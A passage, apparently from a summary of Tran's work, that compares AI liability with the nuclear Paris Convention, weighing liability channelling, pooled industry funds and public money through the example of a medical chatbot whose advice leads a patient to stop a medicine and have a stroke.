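The layers add up to at least €1.5 billion. Pooling works because serious accidents are rare, so many parties can each pay a little towards a loss that would ruin any one of them. Tran includes environmental harm in the comparison mostly as a warning, because it builds up slowly, is hard to trace to anyone, and gives each government a reason to leave the cost to others. Tran expects some AI harms, such as the gradual effects of biased systems, to be similar.

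Channelling is hard to copy because AI has no equivalent of the plant operator, a large company that controls the whole site. Tran's medical chatbot, for example, was built by a Southeast Asian company on an American open model. Suppose a patient follows the chatbot's advice, stops taking a medicine and has a stroke. If the law channels liability to the local company, the patient knows whom to claim from and needn't prove carelessness. But a start-up may have no money, and local insurers may not offer cover. Exclusive channelling could leave the patient worse off, because it would remove any claim against the American developer.

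Channelling liability to the developer would give the patient a richer defendant, but the developer may not know the chatbot exists. Developers might stop releasing open models in response, one form of the chilling effect that Tran discusses. A pooled fund avoids the need to choose a defendant, since the patient would apply to the fund and companies throughout the supply chain could pay into it. The patient would still have to show that the advice contributed to the stroke.

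The fund would need a definition of an "AI incident", which would reopen the argument about definitions, and payouts would depend directly on the answer. A patient who followed the same bad advice from a leaflet would get nothing from the fund. Supporters can defend this difference by arguing that the AI industry would be paying for risks it creates, but that argument is weaker if taxpayers contribute.

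Tran takes seriously the objection to using public money. Governments supported vaccination because it protected everyone, whereas private companies mostly develop AI for profit. A state guarantee could leave the public covering losses while companies keep the profits, and give companies less reason to be careful. Using public money only after insurance and industry contributions run out would reduce this problem but not remove it.

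Germany and Austria contested channelling on grounds of justice when governments drafted the Paris Convention, because paying victims through the operator can let a negligent supplier escape liability. An AI fund could address this by paying the victim first and then suing the company at fault. That would preserve some of the incentive to be careful but bring back the lawsuits that channelling was supposed to avoid.

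Countries would then have to agree on contributions. High minimum amounts like those in the Paris Convention could exclude poorer countries, and countries with little AI industry may not want to insure other countries' risks. Tran thinks rivalry between the United States and China makes agreement even harder. Tran does not propose a particular institution.

A national scheme would avoid much of this. Britain could compensate the visitor at the port without a treaty, because English law already governs her claim. It would need other countries' cooperation mainly to recover the cost from a developer abroad.
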